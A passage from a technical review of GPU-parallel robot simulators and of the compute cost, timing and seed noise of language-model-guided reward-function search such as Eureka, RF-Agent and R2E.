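With the same settings, eight H100s, which are much more expensive data-centre GPUs, trained the LEAP hand only about three times as fast as one RTX 4090 (670 seconds compared with about 2,080). Training time for the Go1 varied little between GPUs.

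Zakka and colleagues say this speed matters mainly because reward design takes repeated rounds of training and revision. They cite Eureka as a way to automate part of the work, but they expect the process to remain iterative. *MO-Playground* (2026), a version of the framework for tasks with several competing objectives, also lists easier reward revision as a benefit of short training times. Fast simulators were therefore also useful for designing rewards by hand, which makes it harder to credit them specifically with automated search.

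### MuJoCo Warp and the Newton engine

MuJoCo Warp, a joint project of NVIDIA and Google DeepMind, implements the physics as GPU kernels in Warp, NVIDIA's Python framework for GPU programming, so XLA no longer has to compile it. PyTorch programs can call these kernels directly, so changing the reward function no longer means recompiling the physics. According to Al-Hafez and colleagues, the current version of Playground has moved to PyTorch and MuJoCo Warp.

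MuJoCo Warp's kernels first discard pairs of shapes that are too far apart to touch, then work on the remaining contacts. The solver can stop early once all the environments have converged, and a program can record the kernels of one physics step and replay them in a single launch. According to MuJoCo's documentation, MuJoCo Warp scales better than MJX on nearly every workload, though it targets NVIDIA GPUs and still slows down on single mechanisms with more than about 60 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving).

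*Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity* (2026) uses MuJoCo Warp for a model of the human body whose muscles, coupled joints and contacts produce a large and changing set of constraints. MJX handles such models inefficiently because its array sizes are fixed.

MuJoCo Warp still needs an upper limit on contacts and constraints, and lower limits make it faster. If a simulation exceeds a limit, its behaviour is undefined. Al-Hafez and colleagues found that Playground's limits for the G1, 8 contacts and 90 constraints, were reached when the robot was just standing, so they raised them to 16 and 128. An automated search needs a generous margin, because a candidate reward function that teaches a robot to crawl can produce many more contacts than one that teaches it to walk. MuJoCo Warp records when an environment exceeds a limit, so a search program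 could reject that run.

Newton, the engine that Isaac Lab 3.0 offers alongside PhysX, includes MuJoCo Warp as one of several solvers. Another solver, Kamino, handles mechanisms with closed loops, such as some robot legs. NVIDIA, Google DeepMind and Disney Research founded Newton, and version 1.0 came out in March 2026. Switching from PhysX to Newton requires no change to the reward function or the PPO code, so a search could test the same candidate on both engines.

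In the developer post *Newton Adds Contact-Rich Manipulation and Locomotion Capabilities for Industrial Robotics*, NVIDIA claims that MuJoCo Warp is 252 times as fast as MuJoCo XLA (MJX) for locomotion and 475 times as fast for manipulation. These are NVIDIA's figures for its own software, measured on its RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs.

Al-Hafez and colleagues provide a more independent comparison, since their library supports both simulators. They rebuilt walking tasks from two other frameworks, mjlab and Playground, and checked that the observations, rewards and episode endings matched the originals. They ran each task on one RTX 4090. The GPU figures below are environment steps per second with 8,192 parallel environments and no learning.

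| G1 task and permitted contacts | MuJoCo, eight CPU processes | MJX | MuJoCo Warp | Warp relative to MJX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mjlab task, whole body | 8,296 | 7,574 | 377,642 | 50 times |
| mjlab task, feet and floor only | 8,623 | 71,557 | 394,745 | 5.5 times |
| Playground task, five contact pairs | 14,263 | 220,322 | 727,907 | 3.3 times |
| LocoMuJoCo's own task, eight foot contacts | not measured | 325,174 | 831,463 | 2.6 times |

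MuJoCo Warp was faster than MJX in every case, by 2.6 to 50 times, depending mostly on how poorly the scene suited MJX. NVIDIA's figure of 252 times may well be accurate for a bigger GPU and a scene with even more possible contacts, but it is a poor guide to what a user of Playground's walking tasks would gain by switching. All the tasks in this comparison involve walking, so they can't be used to check the figure for manipulation.

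### What a speed figure counts

The table also shows how much a simulator's speed depends on the scene. MJX ran the same robot on the same GPU at speeds from 7,574 to 325,174 steps per second. Most of the speedup comes from fewer contacts, and the rest from fewer solver iterations and other task settings. A simulator's speed on a scene with few contacts, such as a pole on a cart or an aircraft in flight, is therefore a poor guide to its speed on a hand manipulating an object.

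The unit matters as well. A policy usually chooses an action only after several physics steps, which keep the simulation stable. In the mjlab task, each environment step contains four physics steps, so MuJoCo Warp's 377,642 environment steps amount to 1.5 million physics steps. Playground's cube-picking arm and the muscle model both use ten physics steps per action. *GPUSimBench* (2026), a benchmark of GPU-parallel simulators, counts physics steps:

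$$\text{FPS} = \frac{N_{\text{env}} \times N_{\text{step}}}{T_{\text{step}}}$$

where $N_{\text{env}}$ is the number of parallel environments, $N_{\text{step}}$ the number of physics steps in each and $T_{\text{step}}$ the time they take. To estimate training time from such a figure, one has to divide it by the number of physics steps per action.

*GPUSimBench* leaves a warm-up period out of the timing, as do Al-Hafez and colleagues. This is reasonable for measuring steady speed, but it can hide compilation time, which a reward search in JAX incurs again for each candidate. Al-Hafez and colleagues also fed the robot zero actions and switched off mjlab's random variation of the physics. With the variation on and mjlab's usual integration method, its speed fell from 393,000 to 313,000 steps per second.

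### The choice of CPU baseline

Large speedups over a CPU often depend on comparison with a slow CPU program. MuJoCo's documentation compares MuJoCo XLA (MJX) with the ordinary CPU version on a scene with one humanoid. MJX ran 950,000 steps per second on an A100. The CPU version ran 1.8 million, almost twice as many, on a 64-core AMD processor, and 650,000 on an Apple M3 Max, a laptop chip. MJX was faster than the AMD processor only on a machine with eight TPU chips, where it ran 2.7 million.

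These figures cover only the physics. When the policy trains on a GPU, the CPU's results must also be copied to it, which may limit overall speed. Zakka and colleagues also point out that processors with many cores are uncommon, while a typical GPU is far more powerful than a typical CPU. Still, a group with a 64-core machine and a simple task could have run simulation steps about as fast as one with an A100.

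Al-Hafez and colleagues made a fuller comparison by including observations and rewards in their tests. In the mjlab task with whole-body contacts, eight CPU processes were slightly faster than MJX on a GPU, and MuJoCo Warp was about 46 times as fast as the eight processes. Their processor has 24 cores, so using all of them would have narrowed MuJoCo Warp's lead.

Isaac Gym's 300-fold gain in the humanoid imitation task also depends on the baseline, a PyBullet program that ran at about 360 steps per second on 16 CPU cores. A single CPU process running MuJoCo reached 1,126 steps per second in the mjlab task. The tasks and processors differ, and the PyBullet figure includes time spent on learning, but a well-optimised CPU simulator would probably have made the gain much smaller.

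*FALCON-S* (2026) describes a simulator for fixed-wing aircraft that fly close to the ground. On an RTX 4090, its Warp version ran 19.5 million steps per second with 16,384 environments. Its listed speedup of 33,029 times is relative to a baseline of about 590 steps per second. The speedup over the same desktop's CPU at full load is only about 1,000 times.

### From throughput to training time

A faster simulator shortens only the part of training that it performs. If simulation takes $t_s$ seconds of a run and everything else takes $t_u$, then a simulator that is $k$ times as fast speeds up the whole run by

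$$G = \frac{t_s + t_u}{t_s/k + t_u}$$

The Warp version of the simulator in *FALCON-S* is 7.5 times as fast as an earlier PyTorch version, which already ran on the GPU at 2.6 million steps per second. With Warp, simulation takes up less than 10 percent of the training time, and gradient updates take up most of the rest. If a run with Warp lasts 100 seconds, with 10 seconds for simulation and 90 for everything else, the same run with PyTorch would need 75 seconds for simulation and last 165 seconds. The 7.5-fold gain in throughput would therefore make training only 1.65 times as fast, and the speedup would be smaller if simulation took up less than 10 percent of the time.

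Moving from the CPU to the GPU still makes a large difference. If a CPU simulator ran at a thousandth of Warp's speed, simulation would take 10,000 seconds instead of 10, and the whole run would take 10,090 seconds, or nearly three hours, instead of 100 seconds. Training is therefore about a hundred times faster with Warp, compared with a thousandfold gain in simulation throughput. That can still determine whether someone is able to train hundreds of candidates. Speeding up the simulator further could save at most the remaining 10 seconds per candidate.

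A faster simulator can shorten training even less when the policy learns from images. In Playground's pole-balancing task with camera images, physics alone ran at 1.37 million steps per second, but full PPO training ran at 31,300. Physics took 2 percent of the training time and policy updates took 91 percent.

The learning algorithm can also affect training speed. On pole balancing without a camera, PPO processed 719,000 steps per second in Playground. Soft actor-critic, which reuses old data and makes more updates per step, processed only 31,000. A standard run had 60 million steps with PPO and 5 million with soft actor-critic, so the soft actor-critic run took only about twice as long, even though PPO's throughput was 23 times higher.

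Comparing training times is more useful than comparing throughputs. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025), which trains simulated animals to imitate recorded movements, reports up to 40 times the throughput of an earlier CPU program for a fruit fly. The earlier program used a different learning algorithm, so the paper also compares how long each program took to learn the same movement, and MIMIC-MJX was again faster. For a reward search, benchmarks also need to measure the time from new reward code to a task score, including any compilation and the final test of the policy.

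## Calculating the cost of a whole search

Once a research group knows how long it takes to get from new reward code to a task score, it can estimate the cost of a whole search by multiplication. The machine time, added up over every computer in use, is

$$M = N k\left(\frac{S}{v} + h\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of candidates, $k$ is the number of training runs per candidate (each with a different random seed), and $S$ is the number of environment steps in a run. $v$ is the throughput with policy updates included, and $h$ is the fixed overhead of a run, such as compilation and the final test of the policy. The bill in money is

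$$\text{cost} = pM + qN$$

where $p$ is the hourly price of a machine and $q$ is the price of the language-model calls for one candidate.

Published searches fit this arithmetic. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested 50 reward functions for training a language model, at 40 to 50 minutes each. That comes to 33 to 42 hours, and the search took about 40 hours on one GPU. Some searches have much slower inner loops. *Large Language Model-Guided Evolutionary Discovery of Native Neural Architectures* (2026) describes a search over network designs rather than reward functions, with 151 candidates at about 21 GPU-hours each, for a total of 3,171 GPU-hours, or 132 days on a single GPU.

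### Rounds and machines

Wall-clock time depends on how the search arranges its candidates. Those in the same round are independent and can train at the same time. The next round has to wait, because the language model revises the reward functions using the results. With enough machines, the wall-clock time is

$$W = G\,(t + \ell)$$

where $G$ is the number of rounds, $t$ is the time for one training run and $\ell$ is the time the language model needs to write the next batch. A cluster can widen a round from 10 candidates to 100, but it can't start the second round before the first has finished. Once every run in a round has its own machine, only shorter runs or fewer rounds save time. A cluster can also split a single run across many machines, as OpenAI did for its robot hand. This counts as a faster inner loop, and the limits on useful batch sizes for PPO apply to it too.

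For each task, Ma and colleagues ran five independent searches, each with five rounds of 16 candidates. With one seed per candidate, this budget requires 400 training runs. Because the searches don't depend on each other, up to 80 runs can go on at once.

| Time per training run | Total machine time | Wait with 1 machine | Wait with 16 machines | Wait with 80 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 67 hours | 2.8 days | 4.2 hours | 50 minutes |
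| 1 hour | 400 hours | 17 days | 25 hours | 5 hours |
| 100 hours | 40,000 hours | 4.6 years | 104 days | 21 days |

An hour per run is realistic for a GPU-parallel simulator, since full runs in Isaac Gym take about 27 minutes for the humanoid and 73 minutes for the Shadow Hand. If each run took 100 times as long, a group with one machine would have to give up the search. A group with 80 machines could still finish in three weeks, but adding more machines wouldn't shorten the search further.

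Searches that test the same number of candidates can take very different amounts of time, so a budget stated in candidates or environment steps doesn't show how long a search will take. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, most searches had a budget of 128 candidates, but the batch size depended on the method. R★ produced 16 candidates per round, so it needed about eight rounds. Eureka, set to four per round, needed 32. ShinkaEvolve, a general system for evolving programs, proposed one candidate at a time and needed 128. If each run took an hour and there were enough machines to run a whole round at once, these searches would take about 8 hours, 32 hours and more than five days.

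A round also lasts as long as its slowest run. On one of the hand tasks, Li and colleagues measured an average of 44 minutes per candidate, but a tenth of the candidates took more than 62 minutes. If the times are independent, a round of 16 has about an 80 percent chance of including at least one candidate that slow. A search can avoid some of this waiting by starting new candidates before the whole round has finished. In *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026), which covers language-model training, up to three agents each develop their own series of five candidates and share their results as they arrive. Three agents can produce 15 candidates without waiting for one another.

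Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, shortened the chain in another way. In the standard version of their search on a text-based household task, every candidate trained from the same starting model for 40 epochs (passes through the training data). The search had 16 rounds, so the chain was 640 epochs long. In a second version, each round continued from the best policy of the previous round and lasted only 10 epochs, so ten rounds took 100 epochs, as long as one ordinary training run. The second version also succeeded more often on unfamiliar tasks (76 percent compared with 65 percent). But it produces a separate reward function for each stage of training, so a group that wants a single reusable one would still need full runs.

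Even a large search can be quick on CPUs if each round trains many agents in parallel and each environment step takes little compute. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) searched for reward functions with 12 adjustable numbers for agents in small grid worlds. One search used CMA-ES, an evolution strategy, for 12 rounds of 10 candidates. Each candidate trained on two tasks with three seeds, so a round contained 60 runs. A second search tested 120 randomly chosen candidates, which could all have trained at once. Together with a final retest, the two searches took 1,560 PPO runs of about two million steps each. According to the public timestamps, all of this took at most 97 minutes, so the CMA-ES rounds averaged less than eight minutes each.

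### The same search on a CPU cluster

Suppose simulation takes 50 minutes of a one-hour run on a GPU, and policy updates and everything else take 10. This is close to the split in Isaac Lab's figures for a humanoid or a robot hand. CPU cores can run the simulation instead, while a GPU still does the updates. The price of the search then depends on how many cores are needed to match the GPU's simulation speed, and that number differs widely between the earlier benchmarks.

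Cloud prices vary by provider and change often, so the costs below assume round prices of $2 an hour for a GPU and 4 cents an hour for a CPU core. At these prices, doing the 400 runs entirely on GPUs costs $800.

| Benchmark | Cores that match one GPU | Core-hours for 400 runs | Cost, including GPU time for updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo on a 64-core processor and MJX on an A100, physics only | 34 | 11,000 | $590 |
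| MuJoCo and MuJoCo Warp, G1 humanoid with whole-body contacts | 364 | 121,000 | $5,000 |
| PyBullet and Isaac Gym, humanoid imitation | 4,800 | 1.6 million | $64,000 |

These costs assume that throughput grows in proportion to the number of cores and that copying data takes no time, both of which favour the CPUs. Even so, the CPU search ranges from slightly cheaper than the GPU search to 80 times as expensive. The middle row is probably the fairest guide for a robot with many contacts, because it compares two well-optimised simulators on the same task. In that row, the CPU search costs about six times as much as the GPU search. The two searches would cost the same if a CPU core cost about half a cent an hour, or 1/364 of the price of a GPU.

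Most research groups could afford an extra $4,000 or so, but getting the machines could be harder. To finish in five hours, the search in the middle row would need about 29,000 cores at once, nearly as many as OpenAI used for the Rubik's cube. A group with one 64-core machine, plus a GPU for the updates, would need almost five hours per run and 82 days for the whole search, compared with 17 days on a single GPU. The 100-hour run in the earlier example corresponds roughly to simulating on three cores.

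The number of environment steps affects the cost even more than the hardware does. At the speed Al-Hafez and colleagues measured for MuJoCo Warp, 50 minutes of simulation comes to 1.1 billion steps. The button-pressing task used only one million steps per candidate. If a CPU core simulated that task as fast as it simulates the G1, each candidate would need 16 minutes of simulation on one core, and all 400 would need 107 core-hours and cost about $4. A GPU-parallel simulator is therefore hard to replace for tasks that take hundreds of millions of steps to learn, but not for tasks that take a few million.

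Step counts from GPU experiments can also overstate the CPU time a search needs. GPU simulators are fast enough that researchers can use algorithms that need many steps, but with a slower simulator they would choose an algorithm that reuses old data. Soft actor-critic's standard run on pole balancing had a twelfth as many steps as PPO's, and a similar reduction on the humanoid would bring the core-hours in the middle row down to about 10,000.

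### The language model's share

Li and colleagues report how many tokens (the word fragments that language models process and providers charge for) each method used per candidate. Eureka used about 3,900 input tokens and 3,500 output tokens. Their own method, in which an agent rereads the records of the whole search before writing new candidates, used 177,000 input tokens and 22,000 output tokens. At assumed prices of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, 400 candidates would cost about $9 with Eureka and $114 with the agent.

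Both sums are small next to the $800 of GPU time for one-hour training runs. With 10-minute runs, GPU time falls to $133, and the agent costs nearly as much. Some methods also generate many programs that they never train. The network-design search made more than 2,000 language-model calls per round to choose at most 16 candidates for training.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, argue that counting candidates hides much of the cost of a search. They studied searches for programs such as schedulers and geometric constructions. A proposal that revised earlier programs used about six times as many tokens as one written from the task description alone, because the prompt had to include those programs. When both approaches had the same number of tokens, revision won by 5 percent or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. The argument is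 weaker for reward search, where an hour of training usually costs far more than the prompt, but it would apply to tasks with very quick training, such as pole balancing.

Faster simulation can't reduce these language-model costs, or the 10 minutes of policy updates and other work in the one-hour run above. Even if simulation took no time, the whole search would still take 67 machine-hours, down from 400. With 80 machines, the wait would fall from five hours to 50 minutes, not counting the language model. If the model took five minutes to write each batch, it would add 25 minutes over the five rounds.

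### Seed noise and false winners

The example gives each candidate one training run, but the same reward function can produce quite different policies with different random seeds. In Metoyer's final tests, PPO trained 20 times on the plain task reward for a grid world with a key and a locked door, and solved the task in eight of those runs. A search that ran this reward function once could have scored it as either good or nearly useless.

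Keeping the best of many noisy scores favours candidates that were lucky. Suppose 400 candidates are equally good, and their measured success rates vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest score would then be about 30 points above the true success rate on average. With 16 candidates, the excess would be about 18 points. This effect, known as the winner's curse, grows with the size of the search.

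Metoyer retested the three best candidates from each search with new seeds. The scores below are average success rates on two tasks over the course of training.

| Search | Score during the search, 3 seeds per task | Score in the retest, 10 new seeds per task |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.707 | 0.587 |
| CMA-ES | 0.692 | 0.596 |
| CMA-ES | 0.676 | 0.497 |
| Random search | 0.610 | 0.632 |
| Random search | 0.584 | 0.626 |
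| Random search | 0.510 | 0.619 |

During the search, every CMA-ES finalist scored higher than every random-search finalist, but the retest reversed this order. The winner's curse could explain why the CMA-ES scores fell, but not why all three random-search scores rose. Metoyer suggests that the new seeds may have differed in difficulty, but tested neither explanation. The spread of results in the final tests implies a standard error of about 0.06 for a three-seed score of the chosen CMA-ES candidate. Drops of 0.10 to 0.18 are large for a single candidate but plausible for the best of 120.

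More seeds per candidate reduce the noise, but slowly. Five seeds cut the expected excess for 400 equal candidates from 30 points to about 13, but raise the number of training runs to 2,000. Retesting only the finalists takes far fewer runs. In Metoyer's search, the retest took 120 of the 1,560 runs.

Ma and colleagues trained once on each candidate and five times on the final reward function. Li and colleagues used the same seed for every candidate and retrained the winners with five other seeds. These extra runs give a fairer estimate of how good the winner is. But they can't recover a better candidate that the search discarded after one unlucky run, and they happen too late to keep the language model from revising a candidate that only won by luck for several rounds.

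Selecting a candidate whose high score is partly luck also makes later progress look worse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) examines language models that repeatedly improve their own instructions. One of its experiments started from a strong instruction that was fixed in advance, because picking the one with the highest test score would have made the later gains look too small. The same effect may contribute to the diminishing returns that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports from later rounds of reward search, since new candidates have to beat an inflated score.

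New seeds don't help when the task score is faulty. In one scheduling task studied by Oved and colleagues, the best program scored five times the baseline by scheduling only 3 of 300 transactions, and the scorer accepted it. After they excluded such programs, the advantage fell to 2 percent. A larger search is more likely to find such flaws, so some of the machine time saved by a fast simulator should go to checking the winners.

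### How many candidates a search needs

The cost formula takes the number of candidates as given. If 40 are enough, the search with one-hour runs costs $80 on GPUs instead of $800, and the search with 100-hour runs needs 4,000 machine-hours instead of 40,000. If every run in a round has its own machine, five rounds of eight candidates take as long as five rounds of 80. The slower search would therefore still take three weeks, but it would need eight machines instead of 80, which many more groups could afford.

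*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows that budgets of this size can be useful. Most searches run while developing its new search method used only 24 to 30 candidates. The resulting method, tested with 40, scored more than 0.2 higher on the benchmark than the method it was based on. Because both methods had small budgets, the comparison can't show how much either would have gained from 400 candidates.

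The number of candidates needed also depends on how rare good reward functions are. Metoyer suggests that random search did well because only four yes-or-no choices mattered much, such as whether to reward picking up an object. If so, one random candidate in 16 would get all four right, and 47 candidates would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. With eight such choices, about 770 candidates would be needed for the same chance. Metoyer did not test this explanation, and a language model doesn't choose at random. A reward search for a robot could therefore need far fewer candidates or, on a hard task, many more.

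## Experiments with reward search inside Isaac Gym

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks in Isaac Gym in 2023. Researchers have tested several later reward-search methods on subsets of the same tasks.

### How Eureka writes and revises rewards

Eureka gives GPT-4 a short description of the task, some advice on reward code and part of the environment's source code. A script extracts the function that computes the robot's observations, which shows the model the names of the available variables, such as the torso's position or the speed of each joint. Leaving out the rest saves tokens and hides the simulator's internal workings. The prompt contains no example solutions for the task and no reward template. The advice applies to any robot. One tip is to pass a term through an exponential to keep its values within a fixed range.

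In the first round, GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently. Some crash, but it is unlikely that all 16 do. Even if each had an 80 percent chance of crashing, at least one would work 97 percent of the time. In practice, every task had at least one working function in the first round.

Every candidate must return its components as well as their total, so the program can record each component at regular points during PPO training. GPT-4 then receives the records for the round's best candidate, the task score at the same points, and advice on reading them. If the success rate stays near zero, the model should rewrite the whole function. If a component hardly changes during training, PPO is failing to optimise it, and the model should rescale, rewrite or drop it. If one component is much larger than the others, the model should shrink it.

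In one example, a robot hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. The first version of the reward function included a term that grew with the distance between the fingertips and the object, which rewarded the hand for keeping its fingers away. The revisions replaced this term with one that grows as the fingers get closer, made the rotation term steeper, and added a penalty on the object's angular velocity.

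GPT-4 receives only the best reward function from the latest round, even if an earlier round produced a better one. Each task has five searches, and after five rounds each search returns the best of its 80 candidates.

### Results on 29 tasks

Nine of the tasks come with Isaac Gym and range from balancing a pole to turning a cube in a robot hand. The other 20 come from Bi-DexHands, a benchmark in which two Shadow Hands work together to open a bottle, pour from a kettle or throw an object from one hand to the other. The tasks cover ten robots. Both benchmarks came out around or after GPT-4's training cutoff, so its training data probably included little of their code.

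The researchers who designed the tasks had written a reward function for each, and these functions served as the human baseline. Ma and colleagues used the benchmarks' own PPO settings, which the designers had tuned for the human reward functions. This probably put Eureka at a slight disadvantage.

Task scores have different units, such as metres or successes in a row, so the team converted those of the nine Isaac tasks to a common scale:

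$$H = \frac{F_{\text{method}} - F_{\text{sparse}}}{|F_{\text{human}} - F_{\text{sparse}}|}$$

Here $F_{\text{sparse}}$ is the score of a policy trained with the task score itself as its reward. A method that does no better than this gets 0, and one that matches the human reward function gets 1.

According to the abstract, Eureka outperformed the human reward functions on 83 percent of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52 percent. The 83 percent seems to include ties. In the detailed results, Eureka matched or beat the human reward function on all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks, which is 24 out of 29, or 83 percent. Before calculating the 52 percent average, the team limited each task's normalised score to between 0 and 3 because a few tasks had extremely high scores.

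The main results come from the best of the five searches, so they compare the best of 400 candidates with a single human reward function. This is a reasonable test of whether the search is useful, but it gives little indication of what one search of 80 candidates would typically achieve.

Eureka also did much better on the complex tasks than Language to Rewards, an earlier method in which a language model fills in a template. Eureka's reward functions usually correlated only weakly with the human ones, especially on harder tasks, so GPT-4 was probably not just reproducing code it had seen. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 lowered the scores, but they still matched or exceeded the human level on most Isaac tasks.

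Ma and colleagues then used Eureka to teach a simulated Shadow Hand to spin a pen, a task with no human-written reward function. They first searched for a reward function for turning the pen to random orientations and trained a policy with it. They then trained that policy further, with the same reward function, on the sequence of orientations that makes up a spin. The resulting policy completed many spins in a row, while a policy trained on the spinning sequence from the start couldn't complete a single spin.

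All of this ran on a single machine with eight A100 GPUs, and each search took less than a day. A search therefore used at most 192 GPU-hours for 80 candidates, or 2.4 GPU-hours each. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier, one search would cost up to $384, and the five searches for a task up to about $1,900. The full study needed up to 11,600 training runs. Each run used at most eight gigabytes of GPU memory, so the team estimated that four V100s, an older data-centre GPU, would be enough for a search.

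### RF-Agent, R★ and R2E

Eureka shows the language model only the best candidate from the latest round, so a weak round can set the search back, and ideas from the other candidates disappear. Later methods mostly try to make better use of the search's history.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, arranged the candidates in a tree, where each new reward function branches off from the one it revises. The search uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs. Starting at the root, it repeatedly moves to the branch with the highest value of

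$$U = \bar{Q} + \lambda\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\log(N_{\text{parent}}+1)}{N}} + v\right)$$

$\bar{Q}$ reflects the task scores of a candidate and its descendants, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. $N$ counts visits to the candidate and $N_{\text{parent}}$ counts visits to its parent, so the square root favours branches the search has rarely tried. The last term, $v$, comes from the language model's estimate of how likely the reward function is to produce an expert policy. It helps early in a search on a hard task, when nearly every candidate scores zero and so the task scores give no guidance. The weight $\lambda$ falls as the search continues, shifting the emphasis from exploring to improving the best branches.

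Once the search has chosen a candidate, the language model can change its structure or only its weights, borrow components from high-scoring candidates, reason about the sequence of revisions that produced it, or write a deliberately different one.

Gao and colleagues tested 80 candidate reward functions per method on seven Isaac tasks and 512 on ten Bi-DexHands tasks. RF-Agent scored higher on average than Eureka and REvolve, though they ran REvolve without its human judges. They describe all three methods as slow and computationally demanding because of the repeated policy training, and they aim to reduce the number of training runs in future work.

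R★ (2025) evolves the structure of a reward function and optimises its parameters in a separate step, whereas Eureka relies on the language model to rewrite both.

*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five best reward functions found so far in a pool and gives the language model three roles. The Explorer sees two functions from the pool and tries to write something different. The Guardian makes small changes to the best function, such as rebalancing its weights. The Evolver combines two functions from the pool. After a first round without roles, the Explorer writes 12 of the 16 candidates in the second round and none in the fifth.

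On the AllegroHand task, in which a four-fingered hand turns a cube, the Explorer's candidates averaged 4.9, compared with 18.8 for the Guardian's. But the Explorer is useful for finding new structures. When two hands had to lift a pot, all first-round candidates scored zero, and the Explorer then found a working reward function that the other roles could improve.

### How large the gains are

Gao and colleagues and Chang and colleagues both average their normalised scores over their Isaac tasks without the upper limit of 3 that Ma and colleagues applied. The limit makes a large difference because of one task, in which a robot arm opens a drawer. Policies trained with the human-written reward function for this task succeed only about 11 or 12 percent of the time, so a policy that always succeeds scores about 14 in Gao and colleagues' tests and about 8 in Chang and colleagues'. The capped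 averages below apply Ma and colleagues' limits to the published task scores.

| Study and language model | Method | Reported average | Capped average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | Eureka | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| | RF-Agent | 1.70 | 1.50 |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o | Eureka | 2.00 | 1.45 |
| | RF-Agent | 2.68 | 1.58 |
| Chang and colleagues, Qwen3-Max | Eureka | 1.46 | 1.44 |
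| | RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.55 |
| | R2E | 2.49 | 1.64 |

With a strong language model, the newer methods are only modestly better than Eureka once the drawer task is weighted normally. R2E's lead over Eureka shrinks from about 1.0 to 0.2. The gain is larger with GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, with which RF-Agent's capped average is about twice Eureka's.

Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4o also doubled Eureka's capped average, with the same simulator and number of candidates (80). This supports the competing explanation that reward search became workable only once language models were good enough. Fast simulation did not make up for the weak model on the two-handed tasks either. With GPT-4o-mini and 512 candidates, Eureka and *REvolve* reached less than half the human success rate on three of them: placing an object in a bucket, opening a bottle and stacking blocks. RF-Agent matched or slightly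 exceeded the human level on all three.

Each study introduced a new method and ran the older ones for comparison, and the results for the older methods vary a good deal between the two studies. With 80 candidates, Eureka scored 12.3 on the Shadow Hand task in the tests with GPT-4o and 4.9 in those with Qwen3-Max. The human reward function scored 8.6 and 6.9, respectively. The language model may explain part of the difference, but each result comes from a single search, so chance must also play a role.

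### Search times on four consumer GPUs

Chang and colleagues measured how long a search takes on four RTX 4090s, with 80 candidates per task. The last column below converts this to GPU time per candidate, including time spent waiting for the language model.

| Task | Time for the search | GPU-minutes per candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, hovering at a point | 46 minutes | 2.3 |
| Ant, running | 48 minutes | 2.4 |
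| Robot arm, opening a drawer | 1 hour 35 minutes | 4.7 |
| ANYmal, following speed commands | 1 hour 47 minutes | 5.3 |
| Two hands, pushing blocks | 5 hours 4 minutes | 15 |
| Shadow Hand, turning a cube | 6 hours 42 minutes | 20 |
| AllegroHand, turning a cube | 11 hours 57 minutes | 36 |
| Two hands, pouring from a kettle | 12 hours 9 minutes | 36 |

The other two-handed tasks took from just under 6 hours to 9 hours. One search on each of the 14 tasks takes about 86 hours in total, so a group with one such machine could repeat the whole set in four days. The cost calculation assumed an hour per candidate, which was too high for these tasks, especially the simple ones.

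The language model took one to three minutes per round, or 5 to 15 minutes per search. That hardly matters for the kettle, but it is between a tenth and a third of the search time for the ant, so a faster simulator would do little to shorten that search. Tokens for a whole search cost less than one yuan (about 15 US cents) at the provider's discounted batch prices.

### What extra candidates and rounds bought

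A search with a fixed budget can test more candidates per round or run more rounds. Ma and colleagues compared two rounds of 16 candidates with one round of 32. The two rounds gave better results on both benchmarks, so feedback from training helped more than extra first attempts. They conclude that evolutionary search is indispensable to Eureka's performance. One comparison with 32 candidates does not support so strong a conclusion, because they did not test whether 80 or 400 first attempts would have done as well.

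Average scores kept rising over the five rounds. They started below the human level on both benchmarks and ended above it.

In another test, GPT-4 received only the task score after each round, without the records of the individual reward components. The average normalised score on the Isaac tasks fell by 28.6 percent, with the largest drops on tasks with many observations, such as those with robot hands. Besides a score, a training run therefore shows which parts of a reward function the learning algorithm managed to optimise. A proxy evaluation that skips training would lack this information.

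Better feedback may also reduce the number of candidates a search needs. In another humanoid experiment, Eureka generated only one candidate per round, and a person described in plain words what was wrong with the policy's movements. The resulting humanoid ran slightly slower than the one from the automatic search, but a large majority of 20 people preferred its gait.

Chang and colleagues varied the number of rounds and the number of candidates per round more systematically, on three tasks. The AllegroHand score is the number of consecutive successes, and in the pen task two hands must uncap a pen.

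| Rounds × candidates per round | Total candidates | Ant, running speed | AllegroHand | Pen, success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 16 | 16 | 4.8 | 16.6 | 39% |
| 5 × 4 | 20 | 6.1 | 19.1 | 60% |
| 5 × 8 | 40 | 6.6 | 20.9 | 75% |
| 3 × 16 | 48 | 5.8 | 20.6 | 65% |
| 5 × 16 | 80 | 7.3 | 23.4 | 90% |
| 7 × 16 | 112 | 7.7 | 24.1 | 92% |
| 5 × 24 | 120 | 8.0 | 24.4 | 95% |

The number of candidates needed depends heavily on the task. For the AllegroHand, a single round of 16 beat the human reward function's score of 11.4. For the ant, 20 candidates fell just short of the human reward function's score of 6.3, and 40 were enough to beat it. Removing the pen cap benefited most from a larger search, with success rising from 60 percent with 20 candidates to 90 percent with 80. Increasing the number from 80 to 120 brought smaller gains on all three tasks, but scores had not levelled off.

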